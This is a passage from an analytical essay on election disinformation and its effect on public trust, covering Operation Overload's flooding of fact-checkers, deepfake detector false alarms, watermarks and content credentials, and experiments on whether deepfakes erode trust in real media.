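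Gleicher gives two examples. Before the 2018 US midterms, Russian actors falsely claimed to have a large presence on social media and control over the outcome. In October 2020, Iranian operators emailed people unsubstantiated claims that they had hacked American voting systems, and tried to spread the claim from a single fake Facebook account. Facebook investigated and found a related, mostly dormant network whose pages had about 120 followers and whose Instagram accounts had about 700. An operation that small could hardly persuade a nation. But a claim to have hacked voting machines is newsworthy even if it is false, and people who hear it denied still learn that someone may be trying to do it.

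To see why this can work, suppose 5,000 people see a fake and 2 million read about it in the news. If one in 50 of those who saw the fake loses confidence in the election, that is 100 people. If one in 1,000 of those who read the coverage loses confidence, that is 2,000 people. Most of the damage then comes from the coverage, although every article may be accurate. Nobody has measured these two rates for a real campaign, so the example shows only that this result is possible. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's small experiment on alarmist articles suggests that the rate among news readers may not be zero.

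Gleicher advised treating such campaigns as "small and ineffective" and not overstating them. Facebook had an interest in that view, since it was accused of letting these campaigns flourish on its platform. The leaked SDA files are better evidence, because in them the operators treated being feared as their main achievement. But SDA wanted to impress the Kremlin, not necessarily to frighten voters, so any fear it caused may have been a by-product of its marketing.

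Staying silent also has risks, because an operation that nobody exposes can carry on undisturbed, and voters who later learn that officials knew may trust them less. Rid thinks exposing too little and exposing too much both help the attacker. Rid would tell only specialists about small operations, save front-page coverage for serious ones, and take away the infrastructure that operators use. It is hard to take away that infrastructure permanently. *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), from the security firm DomainTools, describes a network that ran continuously from 2022 into 2026 despite the seizures.

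Domestic politicians can exploit the same fear. Before the 2026 midterms, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees had "war-gamed" how to respond if President Trump alleged foreign interference, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026). In one scenario, Trump refused to accept the results. A politician who wants to reject a result doesn't need a real foreign operation if the public already expects one. Every accurate warning about interference makes such a claim a little easier to believe, though that is probably not a reason to stop giving warnings.

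### One video, several motives

All this makes it hard to infer intent from content. The 2026 video about the Senate candidate could have served at least four purposes, and the people involved may have had different ones. The Kremlin may have wanted fewer senators who support Ukraine, while a contractor may have wanted its contract renewed. One of the large accounts that spread the video had advertised for paid partnerships on X, so its owner may simply have wanted a fee.

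| Purpose | What counts as success | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Viewers think worse of the candidate | One consistent story; targets who share a policy position |
| Doubt | Viewers trust the count or the press less | Contradictory stories; accusations against both sides; fakes that continue after the vote |
| Profit | A fee, or income from views | Payments; the same account promoting unrelated products |
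| A report to the paymaster | Press cuttings and large numbers | Internal reports that put media coverage first |

Most of the evidence in the last column is private, so indictments and leaks are much more useful than the videos themselves. On public evidence, the WADA operation best fits the description of an attack on trust, because the hackers targeted a body that had established an embarrassing truth and tried to use the body's own files to discredit it. The forged vote-counting videos fit fairly well, but Doppelganger's clones and the celebrity deepfakes of 2026 fit poorly.

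When a fake convinces nobody, someone can always suggest that its real aim was to sow doubt and that it succeeded. Nobody can refute this without measuring doubt. Attackers also have a motive to make this claim, because a contractor whose party stays at 12% in the polls can tell the client that the campaign still confused the enemy.

### What researchers measured

The most careful study of exposure to a real foreign campaign found almost no effect. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran accounts posing as Americans.

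In the last month of the campaign, an average feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. But 1% of the users, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian accounts, and the typical user saw none of their posts in a given week. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already supported Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between people's exposure and changes in their positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted.

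This is strong evidence that the accounts persuaded few people, though the study provides little evidence about the 15 or so heaviest viewers. It is much weaker evidence about trust, because none of those outcomes is confidence in the election. The researchers' own centre added that the Russian effort "may still have had consequences". If the campaign did lower confidence in the 2016 result, it probably did so mostly among Democrats, who rarely saw the posts but read about them for years afterwards. That would be large-scale perception hacking, even if nobody in Russia planned it.

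Fraud claims from American politicians have a clearer effect. After the 2018 midterms, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to read tweets with unsupported claims of voter fraud or tweets on other subjects. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021) reports that the fraud claims lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and Trump supporters, but did not lower support for democracy itself. Fact-checks from mainstream sources did not measurably restore that confidence.

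This experiment is better evidence for the danger than any of the campaigns above because the researchers assigned the tweets at random and asked about trust directly. A few tweets were enough to lower confidence. But the claims came from politicians whom the affected readers already supported, and the researchers asked about confidence soon afterwards, when any effect should be largest. Viewers have no such loyalty to an unknown account that posts a forged video. They may be more likely to believe the video if a politician or influencer they trust repeats it, which would explain why Storm-1516 works through large accounts.

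Trust in one institution can also rise as trust in another falls. *Misinformation in action* (2020), by Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues, combined surveys with web browsing records from around the 2018 midterms. People who had visited fake news sites trusted the mainstream media less. Moderates and conservatives who had visited them also trusted political institutions more, at a time when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. This would be expected if the sites they read attacked the press and praised the government. These are correlations, and people who already distrust the media may seek out fake news sites. Still, the pattern suggests that misinformation need not lower trust in every institution, and a survey that averaged trust in the press and trust in the government could have found no change.

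Lost confidence can sometimes be regained. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), Carey and colleagues tested two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil, and both raised confidence in elections. One explained how election officials keep the vote secure and prepared people for false claims about it. The other relied on sources that doubters had reason to believe.

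This seems to contradict Berlinski and colleagues, who found that fact-checks failed, but the corrections came from different sources. Readers who believe an election was stolen already distrust mainstream fact-checkers, but find it harder to dismiss a judge or politician from their own side. The studies also differed in year and sample, so the choice of source may not fully explain the different results. If it explains most of the difference, some officials were better placed than others to refute the forgeries of 2024. A Republican secretary of state refuted the Georgia video, although its story suited Republicans. In Arizona the secretary of state was a Democrat, so viewers who thought Democrats were stealing the election had less reason to listen.

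## How fact-checkers, detectors and proofs of origin come under attack

Officials and police could debunk the Bucks County video quickly because they had time to look at it. A long-running Russian campaign seems designed to use up that time. Its operators make fakes and email them to fact-checkers, asking them to check whether they are real. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) gave the campaign its name, though others track it as Matryoshka or Storm-1679, and concluded that the campaign's main objective is to overwhelm fact-checkers.

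### Requests to check a fake

For each story, the operators first post several fakes on Russian-language Telegram channels, then publish them on Kremlin-aligned websites. Accounts on X then tag newsrooms and fact-checkers, and finally the operators send the emails. The fakes include videos with stolen news logos, screenshots of invented articles and photographs of graffiti. A journalist who searches for the story finds it in several places and may think it is spreading on its own. In May 2024, newsrooms received a picture of graffiti showing the three-eyed fish from *The Simpsons*, a few days after French media reported poor water quality in the Seine, where Olympic swimmers were due to race. Forensic software detected strong signs of manipulation in the picture.

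Atanasova and colleagues collected 221 of these emails from 20 organisations and found that accounts on X had targeted more than 800 organisations. The senders pose as concerned citizens, but they write from Monday to Friday and not on the main Western public holidays.

The researchers collected about 250 fakes from the campaign's first nine months. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the third report in the series, counts nearly 600 more since September 2024, many of them AI-generated or deceptively edited. They impersonated over 180 people and institutions. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* estimates that the campaign sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients. That is about 700 each, roughly the number of emails CheckFirst recorded, so the estimate probably assumes that every recipient got every email.

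Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which examines several operations of this kind, found that AI has made them faster and larger while the quality of their content has stayed low. The low quality hardly matters here, because even a crude fake takes up a few minutes of a fact-checker's time.

The campaign was still running in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) documented 141 different videos about German state and local elections in the two months to 28 August. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, addiction and other failings. *A Week in Operations* (Cristo, 2026) found the campaign in coverage of the French presidential race and, for the first time, of Sweden's election during one week that August.

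These smears look like ordinary persuasion, since the 53 politicians came from five parties, none of them the far-right AfD. Smirnova and Meyer think the campaign probably also tries to create confusion and tie up fact-checkers. They cite earlier research that tentatively links the campaign to the Social Design Agency, the contractor that ran Doppelganger. That company boasted to its client about press coverage, so a fact-check may help the operators even if it disproves the fake.

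### Debunk it or ignore it

If fact-checkers ignore one of these fakes, nobody corrects it, and anyone who looks it up may find only the operators' own posts. If they debunk it, they show it to people it would otherwise never have reached. In February 2024 a journalist at the German outlet Correctiv replied to one sender with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted Correctiv's judgement and asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". According to WIRED, even coverage that stamps "FAKE" on the material serves the operation. Atanasova and colleagues add that the operators can quote a careful verdict such as "partially true" as an endorsement.

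The choice is only hard if many people would see the fake without the fact-checkers' help. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) suggests that very few usually do. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, identified roughly 300 accounts active in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The remaining posts attracted little genuine interest. On Bluesky they averaged less than one like each, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which usually means bots supplied the likes. However, ISD did not study Telegram, where some of the fakes may have done better.

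ISD recommends reporting on the campaign only if it gains a notable real audience, the operators change tactics, or a large dataset could help platforms and users recognise the material. CheckFirst's advice is milder. It recommends that journalists who discuss a fake always explain the campaign behind it. ISD's rule seems better for a clip that hardly anyone has seen, and CheckFirst's for one that is already spreading. Neither organisation tested its advice on readers, who might respond to repeated warnings about fake BBC clips by doubting real ones.

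### How twenty emails a day create a backlog

Suppose a fact-checking team can check 40 items a day and normally receives 30. If an attacker sends it another 20 planted items a day, the team receives 50 and its backlog grows by 10 a day. After ten days the backlog is 100 items. If the team checks items in order, a new one waits two and a half days, compared with the three hours Bucks County voters waited for their correction.

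The backlog also continues after the emails stop, because the team can clear only 10 extra items a day and needs another 10 days to catch up. An attacker who begins shortly before an election could slow every check when speed matters most.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the team can recognise a planted item. If that takes half as long as an ordinary check, 20 planted items take as long as 10 ordinary ones, and no backlog forms. If it takes a tenth as long, the team can handle 100 planted items a day.

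Fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe seem to have learned quickly to recognise the campaign's emails. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that staff at Faktograf, in Croatia, took the first few for legitimate inquiries. Fact-checkers soon warned one another, and the emails' repetitive style made them easy to spot. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje, in Montenegro, regretted "every wasted minute", although the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's work as a whole. The published counts of emails and articles show that the campaign caused a lot of work, but not that it delayed any important check.

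Ignoring such emails is also risky, because fact-checkers often need the public to tell them about fakes that circulate in private messages. A team that has learned to delete anonymous emails full of links will sometimes delete a genuine tip.

### A backlog that nobody planned

Too many submissions can exhaust reviewers even when nobody intends harm. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check whether submissions are suitable. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many one person could submit, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than that. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. These generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one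 for every four or five papers. arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October, which Boboris called a stopgap.

Total submissions kept rising despite the limit on each submitter. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October. The limit can't hold down the total if enough new people submit papers.

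The cap also affects people who did nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026) points out that even rejected papers count toward the limit, and objects that human moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. A fact-checking organisation that limited requests from the public would face a similar objection. If an attacker can force it to impose a limit, the damage could last well after the planted emails stop.

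### Detectors that flag real footage

Newsrooms might save time by letting software screen videos first, but most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it classifies most clips correctly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 clips are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 450 fakes and 475 of the 9,500 real clips, so more than half of the clips it flags are real. Its overall accuracy is nearly 95%, slightly lower than that of a program that labels every clip real.

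The problem arises because real clips outnumber fakes 19 to 1. The table shows results for a different mix of clips or a worse detector.

| Share of clips that are fake | Fakes caught | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of flags that fall on real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 25% | 90% | 5% | 2,250 | 375 | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
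| 5% | 76% | 24% | 380 | 2,280 | 86% |
| 5% | 90% | 39% | 450 | 3,705 | 89% |

Nobody knows the right share of fakes for the first column, and it varies with who is checking. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), the deepfake expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, far more than most exposure research suggests. Fact-checkers see a high share, nearly a quarter at Full Fact, so the same detector could be quite useful to them and still do damage if a platform ran it on every upload.

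The last two rows use error rates closer to those that researchers have reported. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tested twenty detectors against ten generators released over four years and found that accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76%. The fourth row assumes that such a detector is equally accurate on real and fake clips, which can't be checked from the overall figure.

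The fifth row takes its false-alarm rate from *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test of twelve detectors that included 9,115 smartphone photographs. Only five of the detectors beat chance on modern AI content. With their thresholds set to suit that content, those five wrongly flagged between 39% and 63% of the real photographs. The row uses the lowest of these rates and a 90% catch rate for fakes, which is generous to the detector. Most of the photographs came from phones made before 2018. Newer phones process pictures more heavily, so their owners might see more false alarms.

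*LAION-Mobile* also found that the same detector could look ready for use or useless, depending on which older dataset the researchers used to set its threshold. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a low false-alarm rate, while a newsroom using the detector may see a much higher one.

Detectors' laboratory results have been a poor guide to their performance on social media. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), detectors that scored up to 99.6% on a standard laboratory dataset did much worse on clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. The study's collection includes over 50,000 clips and 26 forgery techniques, along with the awkward lighting, movement and obstructions of ordinary video. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none of the commercial detectors tested on deepfakes shared in 2024 reached 90% accuracy, and *VendorBench-100*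 (2026) describes those results as markedly below vendors' marketing claims. Both papers rely on the same test, and vendors may have improved their products since.

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that false alarms can harm trust in authentic content. Discrediting a detector is easier than altering a fake until the detector misses it, because an attacker only needs to publicise some real videos that the detector called fake. On the figures above, there would be many such videos.

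### What watermarks and signatures can prove

A checker can look for a deliberately added mark instead of traces of forgery. AI companies can watermark the images their models generate by shifting many pixels very slightly in a secret pattern that people can't see. A detector then tests whether an image matches the pattern more closely than it would by chance.

As a simplified example, suppose the detector checks 100 spots. An ordinary photograph should match the pattern at about 50 of them by chance, while a watermarked image might match at 90. If the company requires at least 70 matches, the detector will wrongly flag about one ordinary photograph in 25,000 as watermarked. That rate is far lower than any in the table, but it still means about 40 false alarms per million genuine photographs. A missing watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one.

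People have good reason to trust a watermark more than a detector's guess, so a false report of one does more damage. Full Fact (2026) found in October 2026 that Google's detector for its SynthID watermark had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five mistakes don't give an error rate, because the total number of images checked is unknown. But a politician whose real photograph is marked this way can be accused of forgery, and one who later posts a fake can cite these five cases in defence. The label is also confusing because "made or edited" covers both an invented scene and a real photograph retouched with AI.

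Signed provenance instead helps honest people prove where their material came from. When a camera takes a picture, it computes a short fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority links that key to the camera maker or news organisation. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change. C2PA, an industry standard, sets out how to store these records, which many companies call content credentials.

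A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, because a newspaper can also sign a staged photograph.

Issuing a credential to a fake can discredit many genuine pictures. Suppose a camera maker learns that one of its keys signed 3 fakes and 200,000 genuine photographs, and it can't tell which are which. If it withdraws the key's certificate, the genuine photographs also lose their proof of origin, unless a reliable timestamp shows that they predate the problem. If it leaves the certificate in place, the fakes keep an official mark of authenticity. The company should probably withdraw the certificate and explain what happened, but this will give critics an easy argument against the whole system.

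Missing credentials cause trouble more gradually. Many cameras don't sign their pictures, websites often remove credentials when someone uploads a picture, and a screenshot doesn't carry the original's credentials. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures are real, and no fake has valid credentials. If 10% of the real ones have credentials, a picture without them has only about a 6% chance of being fake, barely more than the 5% chance for any picture. If 90% have them, that chance rises to 34%. As more real pictures carry credentials, people therefore have more reason to doubt those that don't, including footage from a passer-by with an old phone. But even at 90%, about two-thirds of the pictures rejected for lacking credentials would be real.

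### Triage, shared work and proof from the source

The queue in the earlier example does much less harm if the team stops checking requests in the order they arrive. The team receives 30 genuine requests a day and can check 40, so if it can sort the planted items to the back, they accumulate there without delaying the genuine ones. But attackers can make planted items look urgent. Operation Overload tries to do this by posting each story in several formats and places, so a sensible triage rule would give weight to signs of a real audience and little to the number of posts.

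Sharing work helps even when nobody can tell which items are planted. Five teams that each receive the same 20 planted items a day and check them separately do 100 checks between them. If they divide the items, each team gets only 4, which brings its daily total to 34 items and leaves no backlog. Atanasova and colleagues found about 250 articles on roughly 50 of the campaign's fakes, with dozens on some single stories. Some of these were news reports about other people's debunks, but the researchers saw a clear tendency among fact-checkers to duplicate one another's work. They advise keeping and sharing records of suspicious messages.

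When fact-checkers share their checks, one team's mistake can become everyone's, and attackers would surely publicise it. Several independent checks of one claim are sometimes worth the extra effort, particularly when a forged video of a vote count appears the day before an election, but one check is enough for a fake about bedbugs in Paris.

Proof of where an image came from becomes more important as the image itself provides less evidence that it is real. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* proposes certifying an image as real only if an AI generator can't faithfully reproduce it. The test can be set so that at most 1% of generated images wrongly pass. At that standard, most rival detectors recognise almost no images as real, including the strongest, which is 93% accurate overall. But the new method can certify far fewer images against newer generators.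 Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 (37%) could be certified against a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 (2% to 3%) against generators from 2024.

An institution can avoid much of this difficulty by recording the origin of important material from the start. An election office could sign its footage of the count and publish it before any dispute arises, along with pictures of the genuine ballots and envelopes. Fact-checkers could then compare a suspicious clip with this material and spot mistakes, such as the wrongly coloured envelopes in the Bucks County video, without a detector.

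Signing footage of a vote count only helps people who trust the election office, since a signature shows that the footage came from the office but not that the office is honest. Observers from rival parties could reduce that problem by filming the same count and signing their own recordings, because a doubter would then need to trust only one of them.

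## Does seeing deepfakes lower trust in real content?

Signing genuine footage is worthwhile mainly if people would otherwise doubt it. Rini and Fallis expect them to, because every known fake gives viewers another reason to question the next real recording. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people fakes and then asking what they think of real content or the media that carry it.

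A good test would randomly assign some people to watch fakes and others to watch comparable real clips. Both groups would then judge which clips in a new mix are real and rate how much they trust the news and other institutions, and would repeat both tasks a few weeks later. Each experiment so far has done only part of this, and the parts differ between experiments, so results that seem to conflict often concern different questions.

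### An insult that Obama never spoke

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), by the political communication researchers Chadwick and Vaccari, presented the first experiment on the subject. They used a video that BuzzFeed released in 2018, in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". A split screen later reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice and facial movements.

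The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch a 4-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that ends with it, or the full 70-second video with the reveal. They then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump a dipshit.

| Version | Answered "yes" | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

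The clips without the reveal left more people unsure whether Obama had made the insult, but did not make more people believe he had. Some of the doubt probably came from the question's wording, because nobody can know what Obama has *ever* said in private. But that problem affected all three groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The link to trust is much weaker. Participants rated their trust in political news on social media before and after the video, on a four-step scale. Those who were unsure about Obama ended up 0.175 of a step lower than others who had started with similar trust. The deceptive clips had raised the share of unsure viewers by 8.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures gives a drop of about 0.015 of a step, which is the study's evidence that deepfakes lower trust by creating uncertainty.

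The researchers randomly assigned who saw the reveal, so they can say that leaving it out caused uncertainty. The evidence that uncertainty then made people warier of social media is weaker, because who ended up unsure wasn't random. A cautious person may be more likely both to answer "I don't know" and to become warier of social media after watching a strange clip, even if neither reaction causes the other. Adjusting for earlier trust reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

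The overall effect of the random assignment was close to zero. Apart from the route through uncertainty, the deceptive clips were associated with a rise in trust of 0.005 of a step, which leaves a total drop of about 0.01, equivalent to one viewer in a hundred moving down a step. The margin of error is several times larger. This result neither confirms nor refutes the theory, because an effect of the predicted size would be far too small to detect with 2,000 people. Everyone in the study saw a deepfake, with or without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how seeing one affects trust compared with seeing none.

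Vaccari and Chadwick's newspaper summary of the study, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, made the findings sound much more conclusive. In a note on the article, Chadwick wrote that The Washington Post had changed the headline without clearing it and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings". I think "somewhat" understates the problem, because the headline refers to all news media and the researchers had asked only about news on social media.

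### Finding out that a clip was fake

People who mistake a deepfake for real video have no new reason to distrust video until they learn it was fake. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) studied what happens when people find out, using a sample of 951 Germans. Each participant received either a real news item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. The researchers measured how credible participants found audio-visual media in general before and after revealing the deepfakes.

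The credibility of such media dropped in all three formats among people who learned that their item was fake, but not in the control group, which had received real items. This is better causal evidence than the Obama experiment, because the comparison group saw no deepfake and the question was about media in general. But participants answered it right after learning that they had been fooled, when the effect should be strongest. Outside a study, many people never learn that they fell for a fake, or learn it days later from a fact-checker.

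The lower ratings may reflect better calibration, since anyone who thought 360-degree videos were impossible to fake was too trusting. To demonstrate harm, researchers would have to show that the same people then rejected genuine recordings they had good reason to accept.

Participants also lost confidence in their ability to tell real media from fake, even if they had received an authentic item. Being fooled can't have caused the loss in that group, but taking part in a study that made them think about how hard the task is may have been enough. Liu, Wang and Luo (2025), in *When seeing is not believing*, link such low confidence to cynicism, which suggests one way doubt could spread among people who have never fallen for a deepfake. But readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* who failed a quiz on AI images trusted the newspaper almost as much as before and visited it slightly more.

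### When most of the headlines are false

Outside a laboratory, people usually see false items mixed with true ones, and an attacker who floods a feed changes the proportion. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied this proportion in two online experiments, reported in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*. The 2,735 American participants rated the accuracy of headlines, of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false, depending on the group. Each person rated about 18 headlines, so participants saw roughly 3 false ones in the lowest group and 15 in the highest.

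The experiment that comes closest to testing flooding used headlines rather than deepfakes. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less. They did not rate the headlines as less accurate, and they were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. But they became more overconfident in that ability, perhaps because a long run of dubious headlines makes the task feel easy.

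The preprint of the same study (Altay and colleagues, 2023) supported a more alarming conclusion. Its title ended in "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", which became "Fuels Overconfidence" in the published version. Both versions have the same number of participants and the same five mixes, and both report lower trust, unchanged discernment and more overconfidence. They differ on belief in true news. In the preprint, participants were already more likely to reject a true headline than to accept a false one, and seeing more false headlines strengthened this tendency. The researchers concluded that false news does harm "by reducing belief in true news". The published version drops that finding and reports no change in the perceived accuracy of headlines.

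Anyone who cites the preprint as evidence that false news makes people disbelieve true news is citing a result the researchers have dropped. The result may have been fragile partly because people in the harshest group saw only about three true headlines each, which makes their belief in true news hard to estimate.

The published pattern is odd if participants were reasoning carefully. Suppose a headline seems equally likely to be true or false from its content alone. Given the mix of true and false headlines in each group, it has an 83% chance of being true in the mildest group but only 17% in the harshest. Readers in the harshest group who noticed the mix should have been much more suspicious of such headlines. Participants seem to have noticed something, since they trusted the news less, but they didn't apply it to the individual headlines they judged.

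This matters for attacks on trust because the same flood of deepfakes would lower confidence in the news, as measured by polls, without making people less likely to believe particular true stories. It is reassuring that people would still believe true stories, but this only applies to those who still read them. Someone who has stopped trusting the news in general may never read an accurate report.

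### Doubt about the next clip

The closest match to Rini's prediction comes from a small experiment at the MIT Media Lab. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One group first watched realistic videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, and the other watched videos made by humans. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had seen AI videos doubted the authenticity of the later ones more and were less confident in their judgements. They also reported more disruption to their sense of what was real and felt less socially connected.

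Because of the disclosure, the doubt arose without anyone being deceived, so even a company advertising its video generator might cause it.

The sample is too small to show how large the effect is. If the groups were equal in size, a difference between them had to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, most studies of this size would miss it, and any that found it would overstate it at least twofold. The participants' doubt was also reasonable, because someone who has just watched a series of AI videos has good reason to expect more of them from the same researchers. That person may not apply the same doubt to the evening news.

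A larger experiment found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025. Six had images made or altered with AI, and six had real press photographs, mostly of political events. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The third group saw the same posts without labels. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

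The labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09. They also raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. Among the unlabelled images, belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for AI images, but the increase for AI images was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so it is unclear whether the labels helped people trust real photographs in particular or any image without a label.

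The two experiments can both be right because they compared different things. Wolf and colleagues compared seeing AI content with not seeing it, while in the German study everyone saw AI images and only the labels varied. Labeling some posts also gives viewers a reason to think the rest are real. Participants in the Wolf experiment who watched only disclosed AI videos had less reason to think that about the different videos that followed.

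That explanation must also account for a third result, from Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), who tested in *Seeing Isn't Believing* how deepfakes affect news from reliable sources on the same platform. People normally found such news more credible than news from other sources and shared it more. A highly plausible deepfake weakened this advantage, especially if it was labeled. So labels seem to have made real images slightly more believable in one experiment but reduced the advantage of reliable news in this one. The advantage could have shrunk because people trusted the reliable source less or because they trusted the others more, and only the first would be the damage that Rini fears. The plausibility of the fake may matter too, since viewers who see a label on a very convincing deepfake learn that they couldn't have spotted it alone.

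A deepfake can also affect beliefs about a specific real story. In India, Ahmed, Wang and Bee had people rate the accuracy of a news item, showed some of them a deepfake about its subject, and asked them to rate the item again (*Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure*). *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of 22 studies, counts the results as evidence that deepfakes can change how people see real information about public figures. This effect is narrower than general doubt. Viewers who change their rating may be reacting to what the deepfake showed rather than to learning that people can fake videos.

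Seeing an image repeatedly can increase belief in it. American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to think that an image showed a real person, place or event if they had seen it before, whether the image was real or AI-generated. Repeating the same few fakes may therefore make those fakes more believable, while the amount of fake content may make people more suspicious in general.

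### Real people who look artificial

AI can somewhat lower trust in a truthful speaker even when nothing is forged. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments (the plans were published in advance) with 2,000 participants in total. Each participant watched six short videos of people telling a true or false story about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered. For others, the researchers used ordinary Microsoft Teams features to retouch the speaker's face and replace the background, or to turn the speaker into an animated avatar.

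Viewers trusted the altered speakers less and felt less sure of their own judgements. The drop was largest in the second experiment, in which some speakers used avatars and others appeared as themselves. But viewers were no better or worse at spotting lies than before, and they didn't suspect the altered speakers of lying any more often. In the headline experiment, too, trust fell while judgements of particular claims stayed the same. But this study measured trust in a person, which may work differently from trust in a newspaper.

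Poor picture quality can also lower trust in accurate information. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 333, 355 and 365 Americans, who all watched versions of the same lesson about viruses. In the first two experiments, some saw it with a ghostly second image laid over the picture, a distortion that involved no AI. In the third, some saw a deepfaked face, heard a synthetic voice, or both. Visual distortions and the flaws of the deepfakes both made the message less credible, although the script was the same and people learned roughly as much.

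These viewers marked down a lesson that looked or sounded wrong, whatever the cause. Genuine footage from a passer-by's old phone often looks wrong too. If people come to treat visual flaws as signs of AI, they may reject some of the recordings that are hardest to replace and accept polished forgeries. Wegmann and colleagues ran the experiments in 2023 with tools that already look dated, so the results are better evidence of how people react to flaws than of how they would react to a good deepfake today.

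### People who already reject real clips

*Fooled twice* (2021) found that people were more likely to mistake a deepfake for a real video than the reverse, and that they overestimated their ability to tell the difference. In a 2025 experiment, however, nearly half of the British readers mistook an uncredited news photograph for an AI-generated image. These results don't show that suspicion rose over the four years, because one study used videos and the other a photograph, and they asked different questions of different people.

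Some viewers reject far more real clips than others, even when researchers haven't shown them fakes first. For *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people, in person, to judge 30 clips each. Hearing participants called 11.2% of the real clips fake, while deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, including people with cochlear implants, called 29.7% of them fake. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were also less accurate overall (76.4% compared with 88.0%), mainly because they rejected more real clips.

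If the same rates held in a feed of 1,000 clips with 950 real ones, a hearing viewer would reject about 106 genuine clips and a deaf or hard-of-hearing viewer about 282. The rates would probably be lower in daily life, because people in the study knew they were looking for fakes. Still, the common advice to check whether the voice fits the lips is of limited use to someone who can't hear the voice. Deaf participants flagged 41.2% of the clips in which only the audio was fake, no more reliably than they flagged real ones. Pasternak and colleagues list getting people to reject authentic content as a possible goal for an attacker, and on these figures some people would be much easier targets than others.

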